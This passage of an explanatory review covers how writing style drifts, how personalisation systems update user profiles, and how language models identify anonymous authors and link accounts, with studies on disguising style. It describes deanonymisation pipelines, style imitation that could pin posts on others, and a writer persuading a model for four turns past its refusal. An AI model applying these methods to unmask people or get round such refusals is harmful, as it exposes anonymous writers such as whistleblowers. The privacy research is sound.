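For the oldest reviews, the calculation is (2.5390 − 2.4967) / (2.5390 − 2.4512) = 0.0423/0.0878, or 48%. For the oldest abstracts, it is 0.0048/0.0653, or 7%. The 0.0048 gap is very small and is given without a margin of error, so the true share could be zero. The oldest abstracts were also slightly worse than an empty prompt.

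Xie and colleagues' results don't show that researchers' style ages much faster than reviewers', because the oldest abstracts are probably far older than the oldest reviews. When they grouped pairs of texts by the time between them, the last group began at two years for reviews and at ten years for abstracts. Test users who wrote abstracts also had more texts (114 on average) than those who wrote reviews (70).

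Topic change probably explains much of the remaining difference. Most of an abstract's wording depends on its subject, and a researcher's latest papers are often about the same project as the next one, sometimes with the same co-authors. A researcher who has moved to another field may need little of the terminology from their first papers, even if their punctuation and sentence structure haven't changed. Reviewers, by contrast, can keep habits such as length, layout and ways of giving praise whatever the product is.

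Topic matters for reviews too. The average similarity between two reviews by the same person was 0.488 when they were written less than a week apart, 0.460 at one to three months, and 0.438 beyond two years. More than half of the decline came within the first three months, which seems too fast for a change in style. Someone who has just bought camping equipment might review a tent and a stove in the same week and a toaster two months later.

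Researchers could separate the two causes by scoring only the predictions of function words, or by comparing each user with a stranger who writes about the same subject. Until someone does this, the 48% and 7% are best read as measures of how fast a writing sample as a whole, including its content, goes out of date.

### Updating on selected texts: SPRInG

Kim and Kim's system, SPRInG, uses LoRA to train a small set of added weights for each user. At the end of each period, it updates these weights and a store of old texts:

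1. It scores every new text by how poorly the user's current weights predict it.
2. It trains the weights on the 30% of texts with the highest scores.
3. It scores these texts and the stored ones again with the new weights, and stores up to 50 that the weights still predict poorly.
4. When the user asks for a text, it looks up the two most relevant stored texts and ignores any that are not similar enough to the request.
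5. If any remain, it calculates the probabilities of the next word with and without them in the prompt, and averages the two.

The score in step 1 also contains a safeguard against gibberish, which is always hard to predict:

score = (base fit − personal fit) + base fit

"Fit" is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, without the user's weights (base) or with them (personal). Suppose a review has a base fit of −2.5 and a personal fit of −2.0. The weights already help to predict it, so its novelty (base fit minus personal fit) is only −0.5, and adding the base fit gives a score of −3.0. A second review with fits of −2.5 and −2.6 has a novelty of 0.1 and a score of −2.4, so SPRInG ranks it higher. A garbled text with fits of −6.0 and −6.3 is even more novel, at 0.3, but its low base fit brings its score down to −5.7.

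Kim and Kim evaluated drafts with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the user's real text appears in the draft in the same order. SPRInG scored 0.190 for abstracts and 0.142 for reviews, compared with 0.147 and 0.125 without personalisation. A written profile rebuilt in every period from a sample of the user's texts did no better than no profile. Kim and Kim did not compare SPRInG with a profile frozen after the first period, so their results do not show how much SPRInG gains from updating.

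Most of its gain came from the stored texts, which improved content more than style. For abstracts, the weights alone scored 0.155, and adding the stored texts raised the score to 0.191. In one example, the weights alone produced an abstract about uterine fibroids for a paper on lung nodules, while the version with stored texts got the subject right.

Selecting texts contributed less. Training on the top-scoring 30% gave 0.155 for abstracts, compared with 0.152 for a random 30% and 0.146 for all texts. Selecting texts by base fit alone, without novelty, worked equally well, so the small gain is not good evidence that the score detects drift. SPRInG also trains on 30% of the texts in every period, even if the user has not changed.

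### Updating when predictions fail: WASP

WASP, the system of Xie and colleagues, can instead wait until its profile stops working. It uses one network, trained on many users, that reads a person's texts and produces the added weights directly. For each user, it keeps a numerical summary of fixed size, called the state, and works as follows:

1. It collects new texts in batches of at most eight.
2. For each batch, it calculates a surprise value, which is higher the worse the personalised model predicts the texts compared with the unpersonalised one.
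3. It adds this value to a running total, which cannot fall below zero.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, it mixes the old state with a general starting state, in proportions learned during training.
5. It revises the mixture using all the texts collected since the last update, produces new weights from it, and resets the total to zero.

With a threshold of 1, surprise values of −0.4, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6 would give running totals of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.2, so the update would come after the fifth batch. One odd batch is usually not enough to trigger an update, but several in a row are.

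In the main experiments, the threshold was zero and WASP updated after every batch. Its ROUGE-1, which measures shared words in any order, was as follows:

| Texts | No personalisation | Static version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.279 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| Abstracts | 0.399 | 0.401 | 0.405 |

The static version achieved 89% of the updated version's gain over no personalisation for reviews, but only 42% for abstracts. This fits the finding that old reviews remain more useful than old abstracts. Updating may not explain the whole difference between the static and updated versions, because the updated version started from the static one and then had further training.

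Most updates were also unnecessary. With a threshold of 1, WASP made 36% as many updates for reviews and 26% as many for abstracts, but kept about 94% of the average gain in ROUGE-1.

### Giving less weight to old texts

A simpler response to drift is to keep every text but trust the old ones less. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, present a system called TAP-PER that weights past texts in proportion to

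relevance × (1 + age)^(−a) × (1 + number of steps back)^(−b)

The system learns a and b from data. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a text that is 3 time units old counts half as much as an equally relevant new one, and a text that is 99 units old counts a tenth as much. Old texts lose influence, but it never falls to zero. Removing both discounts lowered film-tagging accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4% and ROUGE-1 for research paper titles from 0.538 to 0.513.

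An assistant that favours a user's recent texts is more likely to learn from its own wording, because it may have helped write those texts. Relatedly, Cao and colleagues warn that favouring recent behaviour may narrow the range of content a user sees.

### Long-term and short-term components

TAP-PER also keeps a long-term component, a list of numbers that stays the same for every request. It builds a second component from the weighted past texts for each request. Film tagging was less accurate without the long-term component (65.7%) than without the weighted texts (73.3%), while predictions of product ratings suffered more without the weighted texts. Different tasks evidently need different mixtures of the two.

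*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) sorts stored preferences into three layers that fade at different speeds. Confidence in a preference is multiplied by e^(−rate × days), with daily rates of 0.01 for stable preferences, 0.1 for those tied to a context and 0.5 for temporary goals. Without confirmation, and ignoring a further learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days, 7 days and 33 hours respectively. A single statement cannot overwrite a stable preference. If a user asks for brevity in a daily team meeting, for example, the system can record this for meetings only.

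Many users' writing can also drift in the same way, as when everyone adopts a new expression. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore combine each user's history with a shared memory in *From Personal to Collective* (2025). They train the shared memory on each time period in turn, so older patterns gradually fade. Another component learns how much weight to give each source for a given user.

### Fast and slow updating

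All these systems have to decide how quickly to believe new evidence. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes the options as revising the stored picture of the user, preserving it, or isolating the new observation from it. An exponentially weighted average, one of the simplest ways to update a profile, shows what is at stake:

new profile = (1 − a) × old profile + a × latest text

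Suppose a user's reports average 20 words per sentence, and the user then writes three texts that average 10. In one case, the three texts are safety notices, and the user goes back to 20 afterwards. In the other, the user has decided to write more concisely and stays at 10. The table shows the profile with a fast setting (a = 0.5) and a slow one (a = 0.1).

| | Fast, passing task | Slow, passing task | Fast, lasting change | Slow, lasting change |
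|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| After 3 texts | 11.3 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| After 6 texts | 18.9 | 18.0 | 10.2 | 15.3 |
| After 10 texts | 19.9 | 18.7 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

With the fast setting, the next report after the notices would have sentences little more than half as long as the user wants. With the slow setting, a user who really has changed would still be correcting drafts after ten texts. The two cases look identical after three texts, so the assistant can't distinguish them with any value of a and would need other information, such as the fact that all three texts were safety notices.

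Ordinary variation matters too. If single texts vary around the user's average with a variance of 20, as in the example of the condolence letter, the fast profile typically strays 2.6 words from the true average even when nothing has changed. The slow one strays 1.0. For gradual, random drift, the best setting satisfies

a² / (1 − a) = D / N

where D is the variance of the true change from one text to the next and N is the variance of single texts. With N at 20, the slow setting is best if the user's true average typically moves by about 0.5 words between texts, and the fast one only if it moves by about 3.2. Few people's habits can be that unsettled, but their topics may be, so a sensible profile would update topics faster than sentence length. The best setting also varies between people, which may be why personal weighting worked so well for Azarbonyad and colleagues.

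Hossain and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in simulated conversations. They counted an update as false if a system stored a preference because of sarcasm, a typo or weak evidence.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | False updates |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent statements | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Static summary | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The first two rows show the trade-off. CAPTURE mostly avoids it by using more than a statement's date, including the history of earlier statements, and by asking the user when it is uncertain. However, it was trained on conversations from the same generator as the test. On an independent benchmark, where it could not ask questions, it was about as good as the recency method at following changes (0.78 versus 0.79) and better at resolving contradictions (0.72 versus 0.58).

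That benchmark, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), tests the danger of updating too slowly. Its simulated users mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, that changes how they want an assistant to respond, but they do not state the new preference at that point. The outdated preference made up 29% of the models' wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors had been spread evenly, and all 25 models in the main test exceeded that expected share. Keeping only the ten most recent turns of conversation lowered the best model's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.8%, because the evidence of the change was often further back.

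To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect, once beforehand and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, and the ratings concerned everyday matters such as food and work style, not writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that real-world benchmarks of personalisation over time are still lacking.

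Users can shorten the delay by saying what has changed. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%.

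## Identifying anonymous writers from their text

The habits that an assistant learns in order to write like its user could also help a stranger recognise that user's anonymous posts. A text can also identify its author through what it reveals about their life, knowledge and interests. Suppose a nurse complains about her hospital on an anonymous forum. She writes "whilst", puts a double space after every full stop, and mentions that she works nights on the children's ward, has twins and keeps bees. Her manager could identify her by looking for the same writing habits in staff emails, or by working out which nurse keeps bees. Only the first method depends on her style being stable between emails and forum posts.

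### Piper's tests of Claude Opus 4.7

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that a language model could name her as the author of text she had never published. She pasted passages into chatbots, including Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7, and asked who had written them. She described the tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
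|---|---|---|---|
| Draft column about a television series (125 words) | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Progress report on a pupil's writing | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K.J. Parker | – |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | – |

Piper used a private chat mode with no stored information about her. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper when she used Anthropic's programming interface instead of the chat application.

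Some of these texts contained clues other than style. Piper writes about politics and education, and the old essay describes competitive debating, which she had also mentioned in public. The film review and the novel are better evidence for style because she had never published anything in those genres, though a reviewer's taste in films can be as distinctive as their style. The model's explanations did not help separate style from the other clues. Its explanation for the film review was that effective altruists are known to love the film. Piper, who is associated with effective altruism, doubts this, and she thinks the model makes up such reasons after it has produced the name.

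Claude failed on passages by friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but some of its wrong guesses were people in the same circle. For messages that one friend had posted in a private chat group, it named Piper and another member of the group. For a different friend's writing, it named another friend. Piper concludes that people pick up stylistic habits from their circle. Alternatively, the model may tend to answer "Kelsey Piper" whenever a text seems to come from that circle. It would then be right about her own texts without being able to tell her from her friends. To find out, someone would have to test many texts by similar writers and count how often the model wrongly named her.

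A reader of The Argument raised a related objection. Piper had played this guessing game with earlier models and written about it, so the newer model's training data might link her name to the game. Another reader could not reproduce the result at first, because the model kept naming authors listed in that reader's personal settings. After deleting the list, the reader got Piper's name repeatedly.

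### Mixed replications

Models have also identified other well-known writers. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, a blog about data and statistics, the columnist Megan McArdle says Claude identified her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. It also identified her from only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, after she had removed the most specific biographical details. A prolific blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could all identify him from each of three short paragraphs, one from an email about ventilation at a dance hall. But none of them recognised him in four drafts of college application essays from 2003. He suspects his style has drifted more than Piper's.

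On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, users who tested whether models could identify them from their writing got widely varying results. One user with a small public presence wrote two paragraphs about jiu-jitsu, which the user had hardly ever mentioned online. Claude Opus 4.7 named the user in at least 90% of attempts on one day, but in only about 15% the next day, under what seemed to be the same conditions. Some people on the forum were identified from their own writing, while others tried several times without success or got the names of better-known members. A Finnish member said that Claude kept attributing his texts to a more prominent Finnish member.

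Some of these trials also gave the model more information than the testers realised. Private chats still included any instructions the user had saved in the settings, and at least one person found an approximate location in the hidden part of the prompt. Someone writing British English from a known city is much easier to identify on a mostly American forum.

With the next version, Opus 4.8, the user who had written about jiu-jitsu got many more refusals and no correct answers. A second, better-known writer had to persuade Opus 4.8 for four turns before it would answer, and its first twenty names did not include the writer's. Opus 4.7 identified the writer from the same text without objection, and Opus 4.8 itself had recognised the writer from 500 words of another piece. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 to avoid the task, or the model may have become worse at it for unrelated reasons, but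 there were too few trials to tell which.

They also cannot show how often such identification works in general. As one forum member pointed out, if a thousand people try it and ten succeed, only the ten will write about it. *Truesight*, a proposal for a proper benchmark, calls most of the evidence anecdotal. It lists several other explanations for success that a good test would have to rule out, including names and places in the text, distinctive formatting, and authors whose work the model has memorised.

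### A systematic test of later models

A much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), counted failures as well as successes. It gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked them to name each author. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples. Most of the texts were researchers' reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

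The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right person for 55.5% of the 15,136 conference reviews by 3,342 reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 48.8%, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for 5.4%. Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, almost twice the share for Opus 5.5.

These results rule out selective reporting as the main explanation. The guessing-game theory also probably explains little, since few of those reviewers can have written about asking chatbots to identify them. The refusals people met with Opus 4.8 have not become a general barrier. Through the programming interface, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of requests. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, so how often the same model answers depends on the product.

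Fame turned out to be essential. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 identified writers with different amounts of public exposure.

| Writers | Texts identified |
|---|---|
| Reddit users with no posts in that community in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Story authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book review site | 4% |
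| Story authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there | 50% |
| Story authors with more than 10,000 ratings there | 100% |

Desai and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon only people's names or usernames and asked the models to rate how familiar they were with each person, from 0 to 3. The models identified 1% to 4% of the texts by people they rated 0 and about 60% of the texts by people they rated 3. This fits Piper's results, since she has published a great deal and the friends whom Claude failed to identify have not.

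It may also explain why the jiu-jitsu test worked well one day and badly the next. When Desai and colleagues ran the Reddit test five times, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 93% of comments by the most familiar users, and almost never right for comments by unfamiliar users. Results for writers in between plausibly vary from run to run. Letting Fable 5.2 reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it rated a little familiar, but made almost no difference for very familiar ones.

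The effect of topic is harder to determine. Some reviewers cite their own papers, which strongly suggests who they are. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of published journal reviews with such a citation and 17% of those without one. On Reddit, its accuracy was 79% in a community about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology, perhaps because its training data contain more about programming.

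Desai and colleagues tested how well Opus 5.5 could identify authors from topic alone by giving it limited information about 34 new research papers and asking it to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases from five keywords, and in 53% from the title and abstract. When it had the full text and the usual question about who wrote it, it succeeded in 76%. The models evidently use more than a broad topic, but the increase from 53% to 76% doesn't measure the contribution of style, because the full text adds references, data and details of the method as well as more style. How well the models would do with style alone remains unknown.

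### Linking accounts by what people reveal

Other systems identify people mainly by content. A well-known estimate is that postcode, date of birth and gender are together enough to single out 87% of the US population. Online accounts rarely state all three, but hundreds of comments can reveal a city, a profession, a chronic illness and an unusual hobby. Investigators could always collect such details by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do it automatically for thousands of people at once.

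Lermen and colleagues' system briefly summarizes what each account's posts reveal, then searches for accounts with similar summaries. A language model compares the most promising candidates in more detail, and the system names one only if the match seems strong enough. A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches, so the researchers report recall at a fixed precision.

The researchers tested the system in three settings. In the first, it started from a profile on LinkedIn, a site for professional CVs, and looked for the same person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked to LinkedIn from their forum profiles, so the researchers knew the right answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before the test. In the second, they separated each Reddit user's posts in the largest film community from the same user's posts in five smaller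 film communities. In the third, they split each Reddit user's comments into earlier and later sets, leaving out a year in between.

| Test | People to find | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Between film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Earlier to later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

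An older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employers or film ratings, found almost nobody.

Agents with web access correctly matched 226 of 338 Hacker News users to their real names, at 90% precision, after the researchers had removed direct identifiers. They also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work, though the researchers could not confirm every match.

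Lermen and colleagues caution that recall may be lower for people who are actually trying to stay anonymous. Someone who links to their CV from a forum has little reason to avoid mentioning their job there. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would.

The system did not need much information about style to get these results, though Lermen and colleagues did not measure what style added. LinkedIn profiles consist largely of jobs and schools, with hardly any prose to compare. In the film test, the system used only what people had said about particular films. For the split by date, the summaries focused on lasting facts such as home town, profession and hobbies, and deliberately left out common traits of tone such as sarcasm. Lermen and colleagues call content their primary signal and suggest combining it with stylometry in future work.

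### Why recall was higher across time than across communities

At 90% precision, the system found 67.3% of people across a gap of at least a year but only 8.5% across film communities. The system had much more information in the first test, so this difference doesn't show that people stay the same over time but change from one community to another. In the split by date, each half contained at least 100 comments on any subject, so a nurse in Portland who keeps snakes might mention all three facts in both halves. In the film test, the system had only opinions about films, and almost half the users had discussed just one film in both places.

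Recall in the film test rose with the amount of overlap, from 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film on both sides to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. In the split by date, a final step that ranked all the proposed matches against one another raised recall from 47.8% to 67.3%, but a similar step didn't help in the film test.

A fair comparison would split the same users' comments once by community and once by date, with the same number of comments on each side. The existing figures instead show that people usually keep the same job, home and hobbies for more than a year, and that a few remarks about films reveal little about who someone is.

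### Short texts and large bodies of work

The amount of text available may explain why Claude could identify Piper from a 15-year-old essay, while verification of reviews on AVShift, the German benchmark, became almost useless after nine years. A verifier on AVShift had only two short texts, whereas Claude had learned from the journalist's entire public output. Averaging many texts reduces noise, just as combining many weak features did in the earlier calculation.

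Suppose two writers average 15 and 18 words per sentence, and single texts vary around their writer's average with a variance of 20. The table compares the typical gap between two measurements of the same writer with the 3-word gap between the two writers' averages.

| Comparison | Calculation | Typical difference for one writer |
|---|---|---|
| One text with one text | √(20 + 20) | 6.3 words |
| One text with 100 texts | √(20 + 0.2) | 4.5 words |
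| 100 texts with 100 texts | √(0.2 + 0.2) | 0.6 words |

Chance variation easily hides the difference between the writers when there is one text on each side, but with 100 on each side, the difference is almost five times the chance variation that remains. The split Reddit histories resemble the 100-text comparison, though Lermen and colleagues compared facts rather than sentence lengths.

Identifying a single anonymous text by a known author is the middle case, where noise falls only modestly, so a large body of work must help in other ways. It shows how someone writes in several genres and at different ages, so an old essay may resemble some of it even if it doesn't resemble the latest column. Piper has written online for her whole adult life, which may be why the essay still matched. A large body of work also shows what its author knows and cares about, which can last longer than punctuation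 habits.

One successful identification after 15 years does not show that most people's style stays recognisable that long. The blogger whose 2003 essays went unrecognised had also published a great deal. Average performance can fall sharply with time while some writers remain easy to recognise, as Zola and Verne did in the study of French novelists.

### False matches among many candidates

A verifier that does well on pairs of texts can still fail to identify one author among many candidates. Attribution is harder because each extra candidate adds another chance of a false match. *AIDBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark of this privacy risk, therefore tests verification and attribution separately.

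Suppose an investigator has an anonymous post and writing samples from 10,000 people, one of whom wrote the post. A verifier compares the post with each person's samples. It identifies the true author 90% of the time, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other 9,999 people it wrongly labels as the author.

| False-positive rate | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
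|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) = 0.9%. The verifier in the first row would have an F1 of 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, which is about the best score any verifier achieved on AVShift. Here, it would wrongly match a thousand people. For a match to be correct nine times out of ten, the investigator needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000.

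A small list of suspects makes the task much easier. For an employer with 200 staff, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would be enough for 90% precision, if one of them really wrote the post. Desai and colleagues tested this approach on 2,000 of the conference reviews. When they gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%, although about 16% of the reviews were by people not on the list. Piper predicts that within a year or two, companies will be able to identify which former employees wrote detailed anonymous reviews. The conference test makes this more plausible, but reviewers of research papers are unusually well-published, and nobody has tested the prediction on ordinary employees.

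A system can also avoid a flood of false matches by naming only its best candidate, or nobody if the match is weak. What matters then is how often it names someone when the true author isn't on the list at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = p × T / (p × T + p × W + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of anonymous accounts whose owner is among the candidates. T is how often the system names the right person for those accounts, and W is how often it names a wrong one. F is how often it names someone for the remaining accounts, where any name is wrong. Suppose T is 50%, W is 2% and F is 1%. With these rates fixed, precision is 96% if every owner is among the candidates, 82% if one in ten is, 33% if one in a hundred is, and 5% if one in a thousand is.

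Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system would still find about 9% of findable people at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To reach that precision, the system could have a false alarm rate of no more than about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested it on only 5,000 such accounts, so even one false alarm would have put the measured rate far above that limit. Having no false alarms in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%. The system may be as good as they estimate, but it would take millions of such trials to show it.

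How far to trust a confident answer also depends on how common recognisable authors are. In the tests on recent public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, which is about 22 correct and 3 incorrect names per 100 texts. If recognisable authors were ten times rarer and confident mistakes were just as common, there would be about 2 correct names for every 3 incorrect ones, and 40% would be right. Confident mistakes might also become rarer, since the model might state low confidence for most of the unfamiliar authors. But someone who pastes in a stranger's post can't assume that the 87% still applies.

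### Style profiles as identifying data

Personalisation adds to these risks because it requires storing what is distinctive about a user. *I Am No One* (2026) had a language model describe authors' sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in plain words. Five texts per author were enough to produce stable descriptions that distinguished the authors in both collections tested. A company that deletes its users' emails but keeps such descriptions has therefore not anonymised its data.

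A profile can help identify a writer even if none of its traits is rare. If a profile lists ten unrelated traits, each shared by one person in four, only about one person in a million has all ten. Real traits overlap, and an outsider can't measure them exactly from a few posts, so a real profile would narrow the search much less. But many profiles also record interests and personal circumstances, which makes them resemble the summaries that Lermen and colleagues' system creates for matching. Someone who obtained a leaked profile could therefore probably use it to look for the user's other accounts, but this is an inference, since none of these studies tested leaked profiles.

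Some services pass people's prompts to a chatbot without revealing who sent them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company behind the chatbot could still recognise people from earlier conversations under their own accounts. They treated the newest quarter of two real collections of conversations as anonymous and compared their embeddings with those of older conversations.

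In a collection of conversations with coding assistants, Pham and colleagues' method linked at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 known users. In a collection of general conversations, it did so for up to 10% of 500 to 1,500 known users. They set the method to accept false matches for 10% of people with no earlier history. If a service had equal numbers of known and unknown users, the general test would therefore produce about as many false matches for unknown users as correct matches for known users. The study also does not show that writing style was responsible for the correct matches. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, links, usernames and project names, but a programmer still working on the same project would remain easy to recognise by topic.

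Some evidence suggests that personalisation depends on the same traits that identify people. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026), a language model rewrote tweets for 250 users, guided by each person's earlier tweets. Two other models, acting as judges, preferred the rewrites about as often as the users' real tweets (49.7% compared with 50.3%). The researchers then replaced the earlier tweets with versions that had no slang, personal details or specific cultural references. These versions kept about 95% of the meaning, but the judges now preferred the model's rewrites only 13% of the time. Since the researchers removed content and style together, the drop can't be attributed to style alone. They also did not test whether the cleaned profiles were harder to link to their owners, so the gain in privacy is unknown.

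A model that can recognize someone's style can also imitate it. For each Reddit user in their study, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and the name of a community, and had it write two comments in that person's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. For 45% of the 166 users whom the model had rated as familiar and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended person. The study did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers, and the model may have relied on each user's typical subjects as much as on style. Still, someone could use such imitations to make an anonymous post look like another person's writing.

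Text written in a user's own style could link accounts that the user wants to keep apart. Suppose Ana from the earlier example writes a professional blog under her own name and posts anonymously about an illness. Without an assistant, she might use 7 contractions per 1,000 words on the blog, as in her work emails, and 19 in the anonymous posts, as in her messages to friends. An assistant with a single global profile might aim for her average of 14 in both. That would remove a difference that had made the two accounts harder to match, and the same would happen with every other habit in the profile. Generic AI text probably poses less of this risk. When a detector had labelled a published journal review as AI-generated, the models tested by Desai and colleagues named its author only 1% to 4% of the time.

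A personalised assistant may make a person's accounts easier to link, but no experiment has yet tested this by comparing accounts written with and without one. The risk depends on how closely the assistant copies the user's writing habits and whether the user lets it write for both accounts. Separate profiles would keep the style of a user's blog and anonymous posts different, but the company that runs the assistant would still hold both profiles.

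## Whether writers can disguise their style

The nurse who complained about her hospital could try to disguise her style in her next post. If she succeeds, her old habits were stable only because nothing had made her change them. Nearly all the studies described so far measured people who had no reason to disguise their writing, so they show how stable style is by default. Writers can clearly change some of their habits. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a ghostwriter who changed her style after detection software mistook her own work for AI writing. But a writer can change a great deal and still be recognisable.

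### The original experiment

Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks. Each person submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing, such as college essays and work reports, and then wrote two new texts of about 500 words each. In the first, they described their neighbourhood as if for a college application and tried to hide their identity by writing differently, which researchers call obfuscation. They got no advice on how to do this. For the second, they read an excerpt from Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* and narrated a day of their own lives in the third person, imitating his style. The whole task took about an hour.

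Three programs learned each person's style from the formal writing and then chose an author for each new text from 5 to 40 candidates. One was a neural network that used nine simple measures, such as average sentence length. Another looked for shared words that have many synonyms, since a choice among many alternatives reveals more about a writer. The strongest was a support vector machine with 557 features, including 403 function words. With 40 candidates, it correctly attributed over 80% of passages from the formal writing. It was the only program that did better than guessing on the obfuscated essays, and none did better than guessing on the imitations. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the programs attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him.

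Brennan and colleagues concluded that amateurs can defeat stylometry with little effort. However, nobody in the experiment wrote a new essay in their normal style. The formal passages were also easier to attribute because a test passage could come from the same college paper as some of the training passages, while the essays about neighbourhoods had no such overlap. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the new task rather than the disguise.

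### The 2026 replication

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, first repeated the analysis on the original texts. They could not recover a few of the original features, so they rebuilt the support vector machine with 552, and got almost the same results. Accuracy again fell sharply on the disguised texts, and imitation hid people better than obfuscation.

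They then repeated the experiment with 65 new writers, whose texts they had collected in 2019. This time everyone described their neighbourhood, and the researchers assigned the instructions at random. A control group of 21 people wrote normally, 27 obfuscated and 17 imitated McCarthy. The researchers also used Google Translate to translate the control group's essays into another language and back into English. The table shows how often the support vector machine chose the right author from ten candidates, where guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The last column, calculated from these results, shows the share of the program's advantage over guessing that remained after the disguise.

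| Essays | Accuracy | Advantage that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | 36.6% | 100% |
| Translated through German and Japanese | 28.9% | 71% |
| Translated through German | 26.5% | 62% |
| Translated through Japanese | 23.6% | 51% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% | 43% |
| Obfuscated | 14.0% | 15% |

Disguise worked, but the first row suggests that the original study overstated its effect. People who made no attempt to disguise their style were already hard to recognise when they wrote about a set topic, much as the journalists were when they moved from articles to tweets.

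The groups are small. With 20 candidates, accuracy was 30.2% for normal essays and 4.3% for obfuscated ones, or about six of 21 people and one of 27. With 15 candidates, the program recognised about seven of the 21 normal writers and three of the 17 imitators, a difference that could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues report that every difference is highly significant, but their tests compare accuracy across many overlapping sets of candidates drawn from these same few people. The results might be quite different with other writers.

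In the replication, obfuscation worked better than imitation, the reverse of the original result. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how well they can disguise their style, and that McCarthy's style may suit a story about one's day better than a description of one's street. With so few writers, the reversal could also be due to chance.

The two studies also differ on translation. Brennan and colleagues thought it ineffective and found that it often garbled the text. By 2019, Google had switched to neural translation, and drastic changes of meaning were rare, though one participant's description of himself as a "drywall and T-bar installator" became "drywall and T-bar information". Translation also preserved some misspellings, such as "optomistic", which can help identify a writer if they are habitual.

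### What people change

Participants in the original experiment told the researchers that they had tried to "dumb down" their writing, and both kinds of disguised text did have shorter words and sentences than the same people's formal writing. The participants' use of adjectives, verbs and personal pronouns also changed a lot, and all of them used more verbs and personal pronouns in the imitations.

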